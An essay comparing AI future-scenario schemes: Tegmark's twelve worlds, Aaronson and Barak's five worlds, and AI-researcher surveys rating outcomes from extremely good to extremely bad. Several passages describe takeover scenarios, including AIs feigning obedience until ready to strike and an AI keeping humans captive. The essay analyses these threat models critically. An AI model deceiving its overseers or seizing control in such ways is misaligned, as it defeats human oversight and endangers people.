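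The two utopias similarly contrast private property with common ownership. Humans go extinct in both the conquerors and descendants scenarios, so a reader who finds one much worse than the other learns that they care about how humans go extinct or what comes after them.

Smolin, in *The Prospects of the Mankind in the Era of Technological Singularity*, quotes Tegmark urging readers to think about the future they would like rather than the one that frightens them, because that is how people find common goals worth working for. Wyatt (2020), in *Life 3.0 Max Tegmark Book Review*, finds it notable, however, that Tegmark recognises no consensus on which of the scenarios are desirable.

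One weakness is that the names imply value judgments. Two of the worlds are "utopias", one alludes to Orwell, and one has "enslaved" in its name. Some readers would probably have ranked the same worlds differently if Tegmark had called the enslaved god "the safe machine" and the egalitarian utopia "the end of ownership".

The names can also obscure how a world works. Wyatt counts egalitarian utopias among the results of a superintelligent AI escaping human control, but Tegmark's egalitarian utopia has no superintelligent AI. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) puts the egalitarian and libertarian utopias in one table row, as peaceful coexistence with or without private property. This fairly summarizes how people live in them but omits that only the libertarian utopia has superintelligences.

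### The table of properties

Tegmark also compares the worlds by asking six questions about each. The table below keeps his questions and the order of his chapter, but its answers come from the descriptions above, not from his own table. "Varies" means the description allows either answer, and a dash means the question doesn't apply.

| Scenario | Superintelligence exists? | Humans exist? | Humans in control? | Humans safe? | Humans happy? | Consciousness exists? |
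|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Varies | Yes |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Varies | Varies | Yes |
| Protector god | Yes | Yes | No | Varies | Yes | Yes |
| Enslaved god | Yes | Yes | Yes | Varies | Varies | Yes |
| Conquerors | Yes | No | – | – | – | Varies |
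| Descendants | Yes | No | – | – | – | Varies |
| Zookeeper | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1984 | No | Yes | Yes | Varies | Varies | Yes |
| Reversion | No | Yes | Yes | No | Varies | Yes |
| Self-destruction | No | No | – | – | – | Varies |

Some of these answers are debatable. The libertarian utopia counts as safe because its definition includes peaceful coexistence, and if property rights failed it would be a different scenario. Humans count as in control in the 1984 and enslaved god worlds, although only a few of them are. The consciousness column adds information only for the three worlds without humans, because humans are conscious. The answer for self-destruction depends on whether any animals survive.

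Four of the twelve worlds contain no superintelligence. Five contain exactly one: the benevolent dictator, gatekeeper, protector god, enslaved god and zookeeper. The libertarian utopia and descendants scenarios involve several, and the conquerors scenario could involve one or more. The libertarian utopia is the only world in which humans live among several superintelligences, and all of them respect human property there.

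These counts don't indicate how likely each kind of outcome is. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, which arranges 26 futures by how much control humans keep and how much wellbeing results, notes that most of them involve surrendering control. But anyone could reverse that finding by dividing the hopeful futures into more scenarios. Tegmark's five scenarios with a lone superintelligence likewise reflect where he found interesting differences.

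### Combinations with no scenario

The definitions of the terms rule out 44 of the 64 combinations of answers to the six yes-or-no questions. If humans exist, consciousness does too, which leaves four open questions and 16 combinations. If humans don't exist, they can't be in control, safe or happy, so the only open questions are whether superintelligence and consciousness exist. That gives four more combinations, for a total of 20.

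If "mostly" counts as yes and "varies" as either answer, the twelve worlds cover 15 of the 20. The five gaps are:

- superintelligence exists, and humans survive without control, safety or happiness
- no superintelligence exists, and humans survive without control, in any of the four combinations of safe or unsafe and happy or unhappy

All five are possible, but Tegmark's list omits them. In the first, people might be caught in a conflict between machines, as in the machine rivalry of the worked example. Keating (2018), in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, a review for Physics Today, asked what would happen if two AIs fought over scarce resources, and none of the twelve worlds covers that case. This omission is serious because the only people in the list who are clearly unhappy under a superintelligence live in a comfortable zoo, so a reader could conclude that extinction is the worst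 that can happen.

In the other four gaps, humans are not in charge even though nothing is smarter than they are. This could happen if a large number of AI systems, each no better than a capable person, came to run the banks, the power grid and the armies, until nobody could switch them off or change their course. People under such a system could be safe or unsafe, contented or miserable. The map of futures in *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) includes a milder case, the "permanent underclass", where AI automates almost all jobs without ever becoming superintelligent. Most people would then have little say over their lives, though the owners of the machines might still have plenty.

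The test can't detect a missing world if a listed world already has the same answers. *60+ Possible Futures* is a much longer list that accepts any distinct scenario its compiler gives at least a 0.01% chance. It includes a successful treaty against building AGI. If people prospered under the treaty, its row would be the same as the egalitarian utopia's, even if property had not been abolished. Tegmark's worlds without superintelligence are a police state, a pre-technological society, a society that never got round to building one, and extinction. Someone who read only his list could conclude that a deliberate ban always leads to misery or poverty.

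Tegmark's list also lacks a superintelligence that obeys willingly. His enslaved god obeys because humans have confined it. Borretti describes an AI with "intent alignment", which reliably does what its operator would approve of, and then asks whether there is one such AI, a few or many. This kind of AI would not need to be confined, so two of Tegmark's objections to the enslaved god, the risk of a breakout and the loss of technology, would mostly disappear. Lord Acton's warning would still apply, and would matter more, because the AI would never refuse a tyrant's orders.

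Tegmark's later work points to another gap. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, of which he is president, called for prohibiting superintelligence and developing controllable AI tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. A world that followed that course permanently would have advanced technology, no superintelligence, and quite possibly ordinary property and governments. Much of his argument against low-tech worlds would not apply to it, because good tools could deflect an asteroid.

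### The preference poll

Tegmark ran an online survey alongside the book, and *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents the answers of the first 14,866 people to take it. He asked how soon AI would outperform humans at all intellectual tasks, whether that would be good, whether respondents wanted superintelligence, and who should be in control if it arrived. He also asked whether an AI helper should be conscious, what a future civilisation should strive for, and whether life should spread into the cosmos. Respondents also chose among the twelve scenarios.

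The survey page charts the results. In his talk, Tegmark described an opinion poll on the same questions but gave no percentages. He said most people wanted superintelligence. They agreed most strongly that life should spread into the cosmos, and much less about who or what should be in charge. Some wanted only machines in charge. He found "total disagreement" on the role of humans. According to SuperSummary, the most popular of the twelve worlds was the egalitarian utopia.

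Most respondents wanted superintelligence, but their favourite world, the egalitarian utopia, has none. Vote-splitting could explain this. If 70% of respondents wanted superintelligence and divided evenly among seven worlds, each would get 10%, and an egalitarian utopia with 15% would win. A simpler explanation may be that some respondents voted for the egalitarian utopia without knowing that it excludes superintelligence. The survey page refers them to Conn's summary, whose entry for that world mentions humans, cyborgs, uploads, the end of property and a guaranteed income, but not the absence of superintelligence.

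The poll's 14,866 respondents chose to take part, and a survey that accompanies a book about AI attracts people who are interested in AI. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, but a large sample does not correct for self-selection. Suppose 30% of the public wanted superintelligence and were four times as likely as everyone else to answer. They would make up 1.2/(1.2 + 0.7), or about 63%, of the respondents, however many people answered. The poll is better evidence that people disagree about the ideal society than of how many hold each view.

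A later survey by the same organisation, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), gave a different impression. It covered 2,000 adults across the United States in the autumn of 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and that only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Opinion may have hardened in eight years, but the two results can't show that because the surveys used different samples and questions. A person can also want superintelligence while wanting developers to wait until it is safe.

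Tegmark put the 2025 result more strongly, saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. If he got that figure by subtracting the 5% from 100%, it includes everyone who was undecided.

### The list's reception

Early reviewers treated the scenarios as one of the book's several attractions. Rose mentions "a dozen or so" and singles out the protector god scenario. Keating says easy-to-understand classification schemes are part of Tegmark's formula for a successful book. His example, though, is the book's division of life into three stages, and he teases Tegmark about the decimal places in their names.

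The list returned to wide attention in the spring of 2026, largely through a video called "MIT Explains the 12 Possible Endings for AI". A repost, Tax Heal's *MIT Explains the 12 Possible Endings for AI*, identifies its maker as the channel Species | Documenting AGI. By April, McGill's *Authorship After the Threshold* (2026) had described a video overview of the list as widely circulated and argued that the twelve worlds reduce to two kinds of civilisation. In May, the podcast Up Against Reality's *12 Ways AI Ends the Human Era* (2026) correctly credited Tegmark and linked to both the video and the book, but its title fits the list poorly because humans flourish in several of the worlds and the self-destruction scenario doesn't require AI.

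The day after that episode, Blaze Media's *MIT’s AI future scenarios range from ‘Star Trek’ utopia to human extinction* (2026) reported that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had identified twelve possible outcomes. Tegmark works there, but the list comes from his own book. Attributing it to MIT may lead readers to mistake it for a research-based forecast, whereas Tegmark offered the worlds as possibilities to think about.

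Seven of Blaze Media's twelve scenarios keep Tegmark's names. Its list drops the enslaved god, the descendants, reversion, self-destruction and the conquerors, although one new scenario, in which an AI eradicates humans because they are in its way, closely resembles the conquerors. Other new entries include a world of boredom, in which AI does everything so well that people lose their sense of purpose, and an "oops scenario", in which people try to build a controllable AI and fail. This last scenario describes how things go wrong rather than the world that follows, so it could lead to the conquerors or the zookeeper. Blaze Media also reverses the meaning of 1984 by having an AI create the surveillance state, whereas in Tegmark's version humans create it to stop anyone from building such an AI.

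## Aaronson and Barak's five worlds of AI

In April 2023, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak published *Five Worlds of AI*, a blog post that uses three questions about the future of AI to define five worlds, each with a whimsical name. They took the idea from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work it takes to solve a problem. Tegmark, by contrast, wrote his worlds first and left readers to compare them by their properties.

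### Impagliazzo's five worlds

The post is modeled on Russell Impagliazzo's survey *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), which considers how hard the problems in a class called NP might be. NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check. For example, anyone can quickly verify a completed sudoku, even if it took hours to solve. P contains the problems that a computer can also solve quickly, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has proved whether P and NP are the same.

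Impagliazzo explains the possibilities with a story. A schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, asked his class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and the young Carl Friedrich Gauss embarrassed him by doing it at once. Grouse wants revenge. He needs a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer he can show the class afterwards, so it has to be in NP. How well he does depends on the world:

- In **Algorithmica**, P equals NP, or near enough. Gauss can solve anything that Grouse can check. Computers design optimal chips and find mathematical proofs automatically, but anyone can break any code.
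- In **Heuristica**, hard problems exist but are hard to find. Grouse might search for a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day.
- In **Pessiland**, hard problems are easy to produce, but not together with their answers. Grouse can defeat Gauss but can't solve the problem himself. Impagliazzo thinks this is the worst world, because hard problems hold up progress and are no use for cryptography.
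- In **Minicrypt**, there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Grouse picks a secret number, applies the function, and challenges Gauss to find a number that gives the same result. People can sign messages electronically, and can write to each other in code if they have shared a key in advance.
- In **Cryptomania**, two strangers can agree on a secret while everybody listens. Grouse and his favourite pupil can choose a problem aloud in class, and both will know the answer while Gauss can't work it out. Impagliazzo thought this world was closest to the real one.

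Four yes-or-no questions separate these worlds: whether any NP problems are hard, whether some are hard on average, whether one-way functions exist, and whether strangers can agree on a secret over a public channel. Four questions would normally allow 16 combinations of answers, but here a yes to any question implies a yes to all the earlier ones, which leaves five combinations, one for each world.

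Each world therefore has a definite mathematical condition, and Impagliazzo explains what would prove that it holds. A fast algorithm for one of the hardest problems in NP would establish Algorithmica. A proof that one method of agreeing on secrets is secure would establish Cryptomania. Minicrypt would be harder to establish because someone would have to show how to break every such method, and Impagliazzo didn't see how to begin.

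He makes his claim informally and ignores exact running times. In theory, an algorithm that takes n^100 steps on a problem of size n counts as fast, but even when n is 10 it needs 10^100 steps. He also sets aside the possibility that algorithms are fast for some sizes of problem and slow for others, in which case people might move back and forth between worlds as technology advanced.

### Three questions about AI

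Aaronson and Barak arrange their own worlds as a tree. A dash means that the tree has already reached an answer.

| World | Does AI fizzle? | Does civilisation recognisably continue? | Is the result good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Yes | – | – |
| Futurama | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI-Dystopia | No | Yes | No |
| Singularia | No | No | Yes |
| Paperclipalypse | No | No | No |

In AI-Fizzle, AI progress stalls fairly soon. AI still takes over or improves some jobs but disappoints people, as nuclear power did. One possible cause is that costs rise so steeply with performance that humans remain more reliable and energy-efficient for most work.

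In Futurama, AI changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It can prove hard theorems and does much of what experts do, at a small fraction of the cost. But people still use it as a tool, and most feel no more inferior to it than to a car that outruns them. Poverty falls. Most harm from AI results from human carelessness or malice.

In AI-Dystopia, governments and companies use the same technology for surveillance, and a tiny elite grows rich while many people lose their jobs. Rulers no longer depend on human subordinates, who could have refused their orders.

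In Singularia, AI no longer needs people to supply data, hardware or energy, and it improves itself ever faster. It becomes something like a new species, as far beyond humans as humans are beyond *Homo erectus*, but it treats humans as a benevolent god would and gives them unlimited abundance. In Paperclipalypse, equally powerful AIs are hostile or indifferent to humans, who go extinct. The name refers to a thought experiment about an AI that cares only about making paperclips.

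Aaronson and Barak assign no probabilities to the worlds, and Aaronson declined a proposal from the forecasting site Metaculus to have a crowd predict which one he would later say had arrived. They hope that stating assumptions openly will help ground the debate about AI's risks. A reader's comment suggests that it can. He wrote that one camp of people who worry about AI is arguing about Futurama and AI-Dystopia while the other is arguing about Singularia and Paperclipalypse, so it is no wonder they can't agree. On the tree, the two camps already disagree about the second question when they start discussing the third.

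### What regulation should do in each world

Aaronson and Barak argue that the right rules for AI depend on which worlds are likely. If AI fizzles, regulation matters little. In Futurama, rules should prevent a slide into AI-Dystopia and ensure that AI does more good than harm. That requires antitrust law and open science, so that no small group of companies or governments controls the technology. Developers might have to run trials before mass release, as drug companies do. Governments would try to keep the most advanced AI from malicious users, but put more effort into defences, such as using AI to protect computer systems from hackers.

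If people knew that Singularia was coming, rules would be unnecessary, except perhaps to speed it up. In Paperclipalypse, ordinary rules would be nearly useless. Aaronson and Barak imagine that almost anyone with a few billion dollars could build a self-improving AI, without the exotic materials needed for nuclear weapons. Perhaps only a worldwide ban, enforced by armies, could then prevent disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, advocates such a ban. Because ordinary rules could delay the end by only a few years, Aaronson and Barak suggest that it may make sense to focus on the other worlds, however likely Paperclipalypse is.

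That suggestion is hasty. As a reader called Bruno replied, a terminally ill patient would regard a few extra years as a huge gain. A rule with a small effect can also be worth having when the stakes are this high. If a licensing law reduced the chance of Paperclipalypse from 10% to 9%, it would have a one in a hundred chance of preventing human extinction.

The advice for AI-Fizzle and Singularia overlooks the possibility that regulation could bring them about. Aaronson and Barak ask whether AI could fizzle by political fiat, in which case regulation would be the sole cause. They also allow that the AIs in Singularia might be benevolent because they were carefully designed. Rules requiring such care could lead to Singularia rather than Paperclipalypse, just as antitrust law is supposed to lead to Futurama rather than AI-Dystopia.

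A commenter called Jisk raised a more serious problem. Antitrust law and open science would leave several developers almost level and racing one another, with very little time for safety checks. Rules that protect people in a mild world would therefore be catastrophic if superintelligence were coming. Aaronson agreed that fear of AI-Dystopia is a reason for more openness and fear of Paperclipalypse is a reason for less. Because experts disagree about which worlds are plausible, he wanted governments to regulate slowly and cautiously.

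The five worlds are useful for testing whether a policy that helps in one world could be disastrous in another. Aaronson's conclusion is less secure, because moving slowly is safe only if developers aren't already racing. Barak doubted that such arguments would have much influence. He expected politicians to promote AI where it made their economies more competitive and restrain it where it threatened jobs.

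### How far the analogy holds

Aaronson and Barak point out a crucial difference between their worlds and Impagliazzo's. Whether P equals NP is a fixed fact that people can only discover, but the future of AI depends partly on laws, inventions and social choices. It could therefore be a mixture of the five worlds or something else entirely, and humanity could move from one world to another.

The two schemes also have five worlds for different reasons. Mathematical implications eliminate 11 of Impagliazzo's 16 combinations. The three questions about AI allow eight combinations, and the tree has only five worlds because it omits the other two questions once AI has fizzled, even though they still have answers. A reader called Tyson argued that AI was already powerful enough in 2023 to lead to dystopia. A police state that relied on AI no better than that would have to be classed as AI-Fizzle,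 although Aaronson and Barak describe AI-Fizzle as a world in which AI does limited harm.

Finding out which world has arrived is also harder than with Impagliazzo's worlds, where a proof could settle the question. In the usual version of Paperclipalypse, the AIs pretend to be obedient tools until they are ready to strike, so people would believe they were living in Futurama until it was too late. Barak suggested changes in gross domestic product as a measure. Growth figures might distinguish a fizzle from an industrial revolution, and an industrial revolution from something much larger, but they wouldn't show whether the AIs were only pretending to obey.

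Another reader, Jonathan, preferred to think of low, medium and high AI capabilities as phases the world will pass through. If the current approach to AI stalls, researchers will try others, so a fizzle may only postpone the later phases unless people deliberately stop. If that is right, only Singularia and Paperclipalypse are clearly final. AI-Fizzle is final only if the halt is permanent, and Futurama and AI-Dystopia could both lead to something else.

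### Missing worlds

The physicist John Preskill asked where to find the world in which everyone becomes a cyborg. Aaronson called it "Cyborgia" and placed it within Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards a cyborg's life as heaven, hell or neither. This answer skips the second question on the tree, which is whether civilisation recognisably continues. It might or might not if people merge with machines, and the post contains no test for deciding.

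A reader, Malcolm S, found a larger gap by plotting the worlds on a graph. He scored the amount of change from 0 to 2, and its value from −2 for very bad to +2 for very good. AI-Fizzle is at (0, 0), Futurama at (1, +1), AI-Dystopia at (1, −1), Singularia at (2, +2) and Paperclipalypse at (2, −2). No world is at (2, 0), where life changes radically and the result is a complicated mixture of good and bad. His example of such a world was *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson describes a society of emulated human minds.

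Aaronson replied that the post had considered such cases, because it says that the same future could look like Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others. Malcolm S answered that both are worlds of moderate change. He was right, and the objection is stronger if, as Aaronson suggested in another comment, the worlds lie on a continuum, so that an extreme enough Futurama is effectively Singularia. In that case, there is no reason to expect only heaven or extinction at the far end.

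In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, Aaronson later imagined a mixed future where AI takes over work that gives some people's lives meaning, while others still find meaning in family, community, art and food. He agrees that something would be lost, but says he would accept this future "in a heartbeat" given the realistic alternatives.

The tree also has no separate world in which AI keeps people alive in misery. A commenter, Christopher, named this world "Suffocalypse" and gave the example of an AI that makes people fight in a boxing ring forever. The tree's criteria put such a world under Paperclipalypse, since civilisation does not recognisably continue and the result is bad, but the description of Paperclipalypse includes only extinction. Another reader, Isaac Grosof, objected that the last two worlds differ only in what happens to humans.

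### What the paperclips stand for

Yudkowsky objected to Aaronson and Barak's account of Paperclipalypse, which gives the AI a strong but oddly specific goal. He uses paperclips to mean any goals whose best achievable result would seem worthless to us, however broadly we define a good future. Such goals needn't be simple. An AI might develop thousands of small desires, 90% of them easy to satisfy. The result would still be worthless to us if the rest required all the nearby galaxies and none of the desires required happy humans or any other flourishing civilisation. He thinks goals that include human happiness are too rare for training to produce them by chance.

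Barak replied that the post presents a single goal as typical, not as the only possibility, and that a thousand strong goals would be much the same as one. His deeper disagreement was over whether an AI would have such goals at all. He argued that most people would recoil from using up all the Earth's resources for any purpose, however noble. People have also learned to preserve other species, partly because nobody can tell what will prove useful later. Barak expected an AI to be cautious too, because it would face the same uncertainty.

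This argument gives humans less protection than it seems to. A reader called Paul pointed out that an AI could preserve the option of having humans around by keeping a small zoo or a bank of DNA. It would have a reason not to leave humans free, because they might build a rival AI. A cautious AI could therefore save the species but keep the survivors captive, as in Tegmark's zookeeper scenario.

### Outcomes without explanations

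Daniel Paleka objected that the post classifies outcomes rather than the worlds that lead to them. He argued that the categories look well separated only because Aaronson and Barak chose examples that are far apart, and that two nearly identical worlds could end in different categories because one person made a different decision. He concluded that the classification gives nobody information to act on. When he reposted his comment on a discussion forum, he added that the title suggested more than this, because Impagliazzo had named important concepts and the new post only listed outcomes. Neither author replied.

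Much of this is fair. In Impagliazzo's scheme, the existence of one-way functions explains why people in Minicrypt can sign messages. Nothing in the AI scheme explains why the machines in Singularia are kind and those in Paperclipalypse are not, which is what someone trying to build a safe AI most needs to know. But Paleka went too far in saying that the scheme can't guide action. A government that changed its mind about the second question would have reason to reconsider an antitrust policy, as the dispute over openness shows.

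### The first branch at the end of 2026

When a reader asked in 2023 which world already existed, Aaronson answered that the present was by definition most like AI-Fizzle, although the speed of progress might suggest Futurama or AI-Dystopia. He thought AI could fizzle if developers ran out of training data. Their systems might only mix and match ideas from the internet, no matter how much computing power they used, and might never discover revolutionary new science without a different approach to AI.

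The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against that prediction. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) credits both people and AI with crucial contributions, and notes that the solution covers only fluids under an external force.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the proof horribly written, but said that it introduces a completely new and bizarre code. A system that could only recombine familiar ideas would be unlikely to invent such a code.

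In November, Anthropic proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Then Anthropic and OpenAI each proved, on the same day, that VP and VNP are different. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this result as an algebraic analogue of showing that P and NP are different.

AI has not stalled in mathematics, but the first question also concerns society. The forum LessWrong, which has adopted the term AI-Fizzle, defines it as futures in which AI's overall effect stays smaller than that of the industrial or computer revolution. A proof about abstract circuits may change little outside universities. The original post lists proving hard theorems among the features of Futurama. The results make AI-Fizzle much less likely, but they do not help to choose among the other four worlds.

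The main disagreement has moved to the second question. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued in July that AI is still best understood as a normal technology unless a break such as recursive self-improvement occurs. He also expected future jobs to be radically different, so his view is closer to Futurama than to AI-Fizzle. By September, Aaronson thought the singularity had already started but was "wildly unevenly distributed". For example, he still unloaded his own dishwasher but doubted that anyone would ever again need him to prove a theorem.

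The 2023 post defines Singularia and Paperclipalypse as beginning only when AI stops depending on people for data, hardware and energy. OpenAI spent at least about $15 million on computing for the Navier–Stokes solution alone, so AI still depended on people.

Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, returned to the same questions on 25 November without naming the five worlds. He hoped that the singularity would be "merely" one for hard mathematics. If it went further, he hoped for an AI utopia. He also wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Such a proof would rule out Algorithmica, one of Impagliazzo's five worlds, at least in its strict form.

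## Good-to-bad outcome categories in surveys and forecasts

In their tree, Aaronson and Barak ask two questions about how far AI goes before asking whether the result is good. Survey researchers often start with that last question and don't describe any worlds. They give each respondent a short scale from very good to very bad and ask how likely each outcome on it is. Thousands of AI researchers have answered, and newspapers have reported their answers in headlines.

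### Why sort futures by their value

The main argument for a good-to-bad scale is that it lets researchers average forecasts across respondents. If a thousand researchers each listed the futures they thought likely, one might list a benevolent dictator and another a world run by three companies. Nobody could add up their probabilities, because the entries would overlap and leave gaps. Every future is good, bad or somewhere in between, so categories on a scale of value can cover all of them without overlapping. Each respondent's probabilities then sum to 100%, and a researcher can average them across the group.

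A scale also suits people who expect AI to matter enormously but can't picture the details. An engineer may have a view on whether things will go well but no idea whether private property will survive. Because the question doesn't mention any technology or institution, researchers can repeat it for decades and compare the answers.

Researchers can add up many people's probabilities from factual questions as well as from a scale of value. CFG's question about a clear front-runner, for example, would work for a thousand respondents. But a factual question of that kind covers only one feature of the future, whereas a grade covers everything the respondent cares about.

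### From Müller and Bostrom to AI Impacts

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom report a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents then assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five kinds of long-run impact on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad ("existential catastrophe").

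Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take their survey, and 170 replied. On average, respondents gave a 24% probability to an extremely good outcome, 28% to a good one, 17% to a neutral one, 13% to a bad one and 18% to an extremely bad one. The last two add up to 31%, which Müller and Bostrom round to a one-in-three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

These averages depend heavily on who replied. The largest group, 72 people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, gave the worst outcome a 24% probability. Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI gave it 18%. Members of the Greek AI association and the field's most cited authors gave it 6% and 8% respectively. If the four groups counted equally, the average would be 14%. Müller and Bostrom disclose that they had organised the conferences that supplied the two more worried groups.

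AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has used the five steps since 2016 in its surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and say how positive or negative they "expect the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". The definition of such intelligence is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, since the machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The two extreme steps also have new examples, with "rapid growth in human flourishing" for "extremely good" and "human extinction" for "extremely bad".

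The table adds a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which used the same steps.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Measure | Extremely good | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | Mean | 24% | 18% |
| 2016 | 352 | Median | 20% | 5% |
| 2019 | 524 | Median | 20% | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | Median | 10% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Median | 10% | 5% |

The first row gives a mean and the others give medians, so it is not comparable with them. The 2023 mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, so Müller and Bostrom's 18% should be compared with that rather than with the 2023 median of 5%.

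In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in December 2024 and published the report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in 2026. Its subtitle sums up the researchers' expectations of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 1,198 more respondents, so its description of the 2024 survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time can't be right.

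None of these surveys includes a question directly about the aftermath of superintelligence. High-level machine intelligence could be only slightly better than people at every job, while superintelligence would be far better at nearly everything. Respondents in 2023 gave median estimates of a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Their answers about the long run therefore cover worlds both with and without superintelligence.

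### Medians and means

One question in the 2023 survey asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 answers. Five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would produce the same median and mean. The median is the middle answer, so it would stay at 5% if the last person had said 100%, but the mean would rise to 23.2%.

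The median is the better measure of what a typical researcher believes. There is a better case for using the mean when someone has to act on the whole group's advice and has no reason to trust one member more than another, because the mean counts the worried minority in proportion to its size. However, a few careless answers of 90% can move the mean a long way.

The two measures can also show different trends. Between 2022 and 2023, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. People tend to give round numbers, and when many of them answer 5%, the median can stay there even as other answers change.

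Another drawback of medians is that they need not sum to 100%, which weakens the arithmetical case for the scale. In the 2019 survey, the medians for the five steps, from best to worst, were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%, a total of 75%. The total falls short because each median is calculated separately, not because 25% belongs to a sixth outcome. Means do sum to 100%, but people usually quote the medians from these surveys.

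### How much the wording matters

The mean of 16.2% is also much higher than the 9% that respondents to the same survey gave to "extremely bad" on the five-step scale. This may be because the two questions had different numbers of boxes to fill in. A person with no firm opinion might put 20% in each of five boxes but 50% in a single box.

Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment in three ways and assigned each respondent one version at random. The first had no time limit and mentioned no particular cause, and the median answer was 5%. The second named a cause, humans' inability to control advanced AI systems, and the median was 10%. The third covered only the next hundred years, and the median was 5%.

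That order is illogical. The second version can't be more likely than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause extinction. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Bostrom's good-story bias would have the same effect, which is a reason to be wary of any survey that asks for the probability of a vivid scenario.

In the survey's best-known inconsistency, the 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than humans by 2047, but put the 50% date for every occupation at 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the gap as a framing effect but pairs the earlier date with Müller and Bostrom's weaker definition, "most human professions", which makes the gap look easier to explain than it is.

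### Different futures on the same step

Suppose two researchers both believe there is a 5% chance of human extinction and a 10% chance that a dictator uses AI to rule forever. The first thinks only extinction is bad enough for the worst category, and answers 5%. The second puts the dictatorship there too, and answers 15%. The survey would make the second researcher look three times as worried, even though they agree on how likely each outcome is.

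Müller and Bostrom's scale had a clearer place for rule by a human dictator, because Bostrom uses "existential catastrophe" to cover more than extinction. AI Impacts replaced this term with a single example, extinction. The separate questions about "disempowerment of the human species" do not clearly cover the dictator either, because a human would still be in charge.

Researchers take this danger seriously. In another part of the 2023 survey, 73% said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. But nobody can tell where they placed a permanent version of such a regime on the five-step scale.

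In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace writes that one of the survey's main limitations is that it is not entirely clear which extremely bad outcomes respondents imagine. Some mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability. A 2022 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues asked only about extinction from AI by 2100. Its AI experts gave a median of 3%, and its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. These figures fit Grace's suspicion, though the shorter horizon and different respondents could also explain why they are lower. The survey therefore did not establish that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as headlines have said.

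The middle category, "more or less neutral", is also ambiguous. It covers both a world in which AI changes almost nothing and the radically changed but mixed world that Malcolm S found missing from Aaronson and Barak's scheme.

Respondents also choose their own measure of value and point of comparison. One person may compare the future with life today, and another with what would have happened without AI. If the second person expects a nuclear war in a world without AI, even a dull and unequal future could count as extremely good. Some may also give weight to the welfare of machines or animals, although the question asks about the impact on humanity.

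The most serious problem for policy is that outcomes in the same category can call for opposite remedies. Fear of dictatorship is a reason to spread AI widely, while fear of an uncontrollable AI is a reason to restrict it. If a government knows only that experts give a 9% probability to "extremely bad" outcomes, it has reason to worry but can't tell which remedy to choose.

### The dispute over framing

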